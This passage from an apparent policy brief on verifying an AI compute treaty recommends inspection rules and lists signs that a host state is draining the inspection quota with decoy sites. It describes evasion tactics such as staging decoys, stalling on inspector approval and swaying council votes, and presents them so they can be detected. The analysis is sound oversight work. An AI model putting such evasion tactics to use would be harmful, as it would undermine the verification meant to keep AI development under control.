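- **Inspectors.** Settle the list of names every year, before any request. The draft requires both the host and the accuser to approve the team, and a host could use that right to cause delay.
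- **Staging.** Prohibit it by name. The draft bans "deliberate concealment measures", but a host could argue that a decoy conceals nothing. Give the experts a deadline of weeks, and let the accuser use any inspections it is owed without another vote.
- **Money.** Fund as many inspections as the treaty allows, including any automatic increase. Otherwise the budget becomes a second, lower limit.
- **Size.** Inspect the largest suspected sites first when other evidence is equal. By the later version's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of training, compared with a week for 1,600.

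Before signing, each government should also run its own version of the simulated year. One team should set the inspection rules and another should choose when the decoys appear and when the violation begins. The rules should work whenever the host starts, not only in January.

### Signs that a quota is draining

The inspectorate should compare the share of the quota it has used with the share of the year that has passed. In the simulation, inspectors had used 60 per cent of the quota by the end of March. A genuine crisis can have the same effect, as Russia's military exercise did in 2014, so heavy use alone warrants a closer look but does not prove staging.

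A long run of empty visits is more informative if inspectors record beforehand how likely they think each site is to be real. Suppose they gave each of 12 sites a one-in-five chance. If that estimate was right and the sites were unrelated, all 12 would turn out empty only about 7 per cent of the time. Either the inspectors' methods are poor or somebody is misleading them, and either way they should improve their checks before using more inspections.

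Several other patterns deserve attention:

- New alerts appear about as fast as inspectors clear old ones, or come in a burst just after the quota renews. Better sensors could also produce a burst, but probably in several countries at once.
- Most of the alerts rest on one kind of evidence, such as satellite images, with nothing in chip records or from insiders to support them.
- The host opens some buildings immediately but argues over others. It may only be protecting lawful secrets, but inspectors should not let easy access decide where they go.
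- The host's allies request inspections and show little interest in the results.
- Council members who used to vote for inspections begin to abstain or miss meetings. In the simulated year this began in February, three months before the quota ran out.
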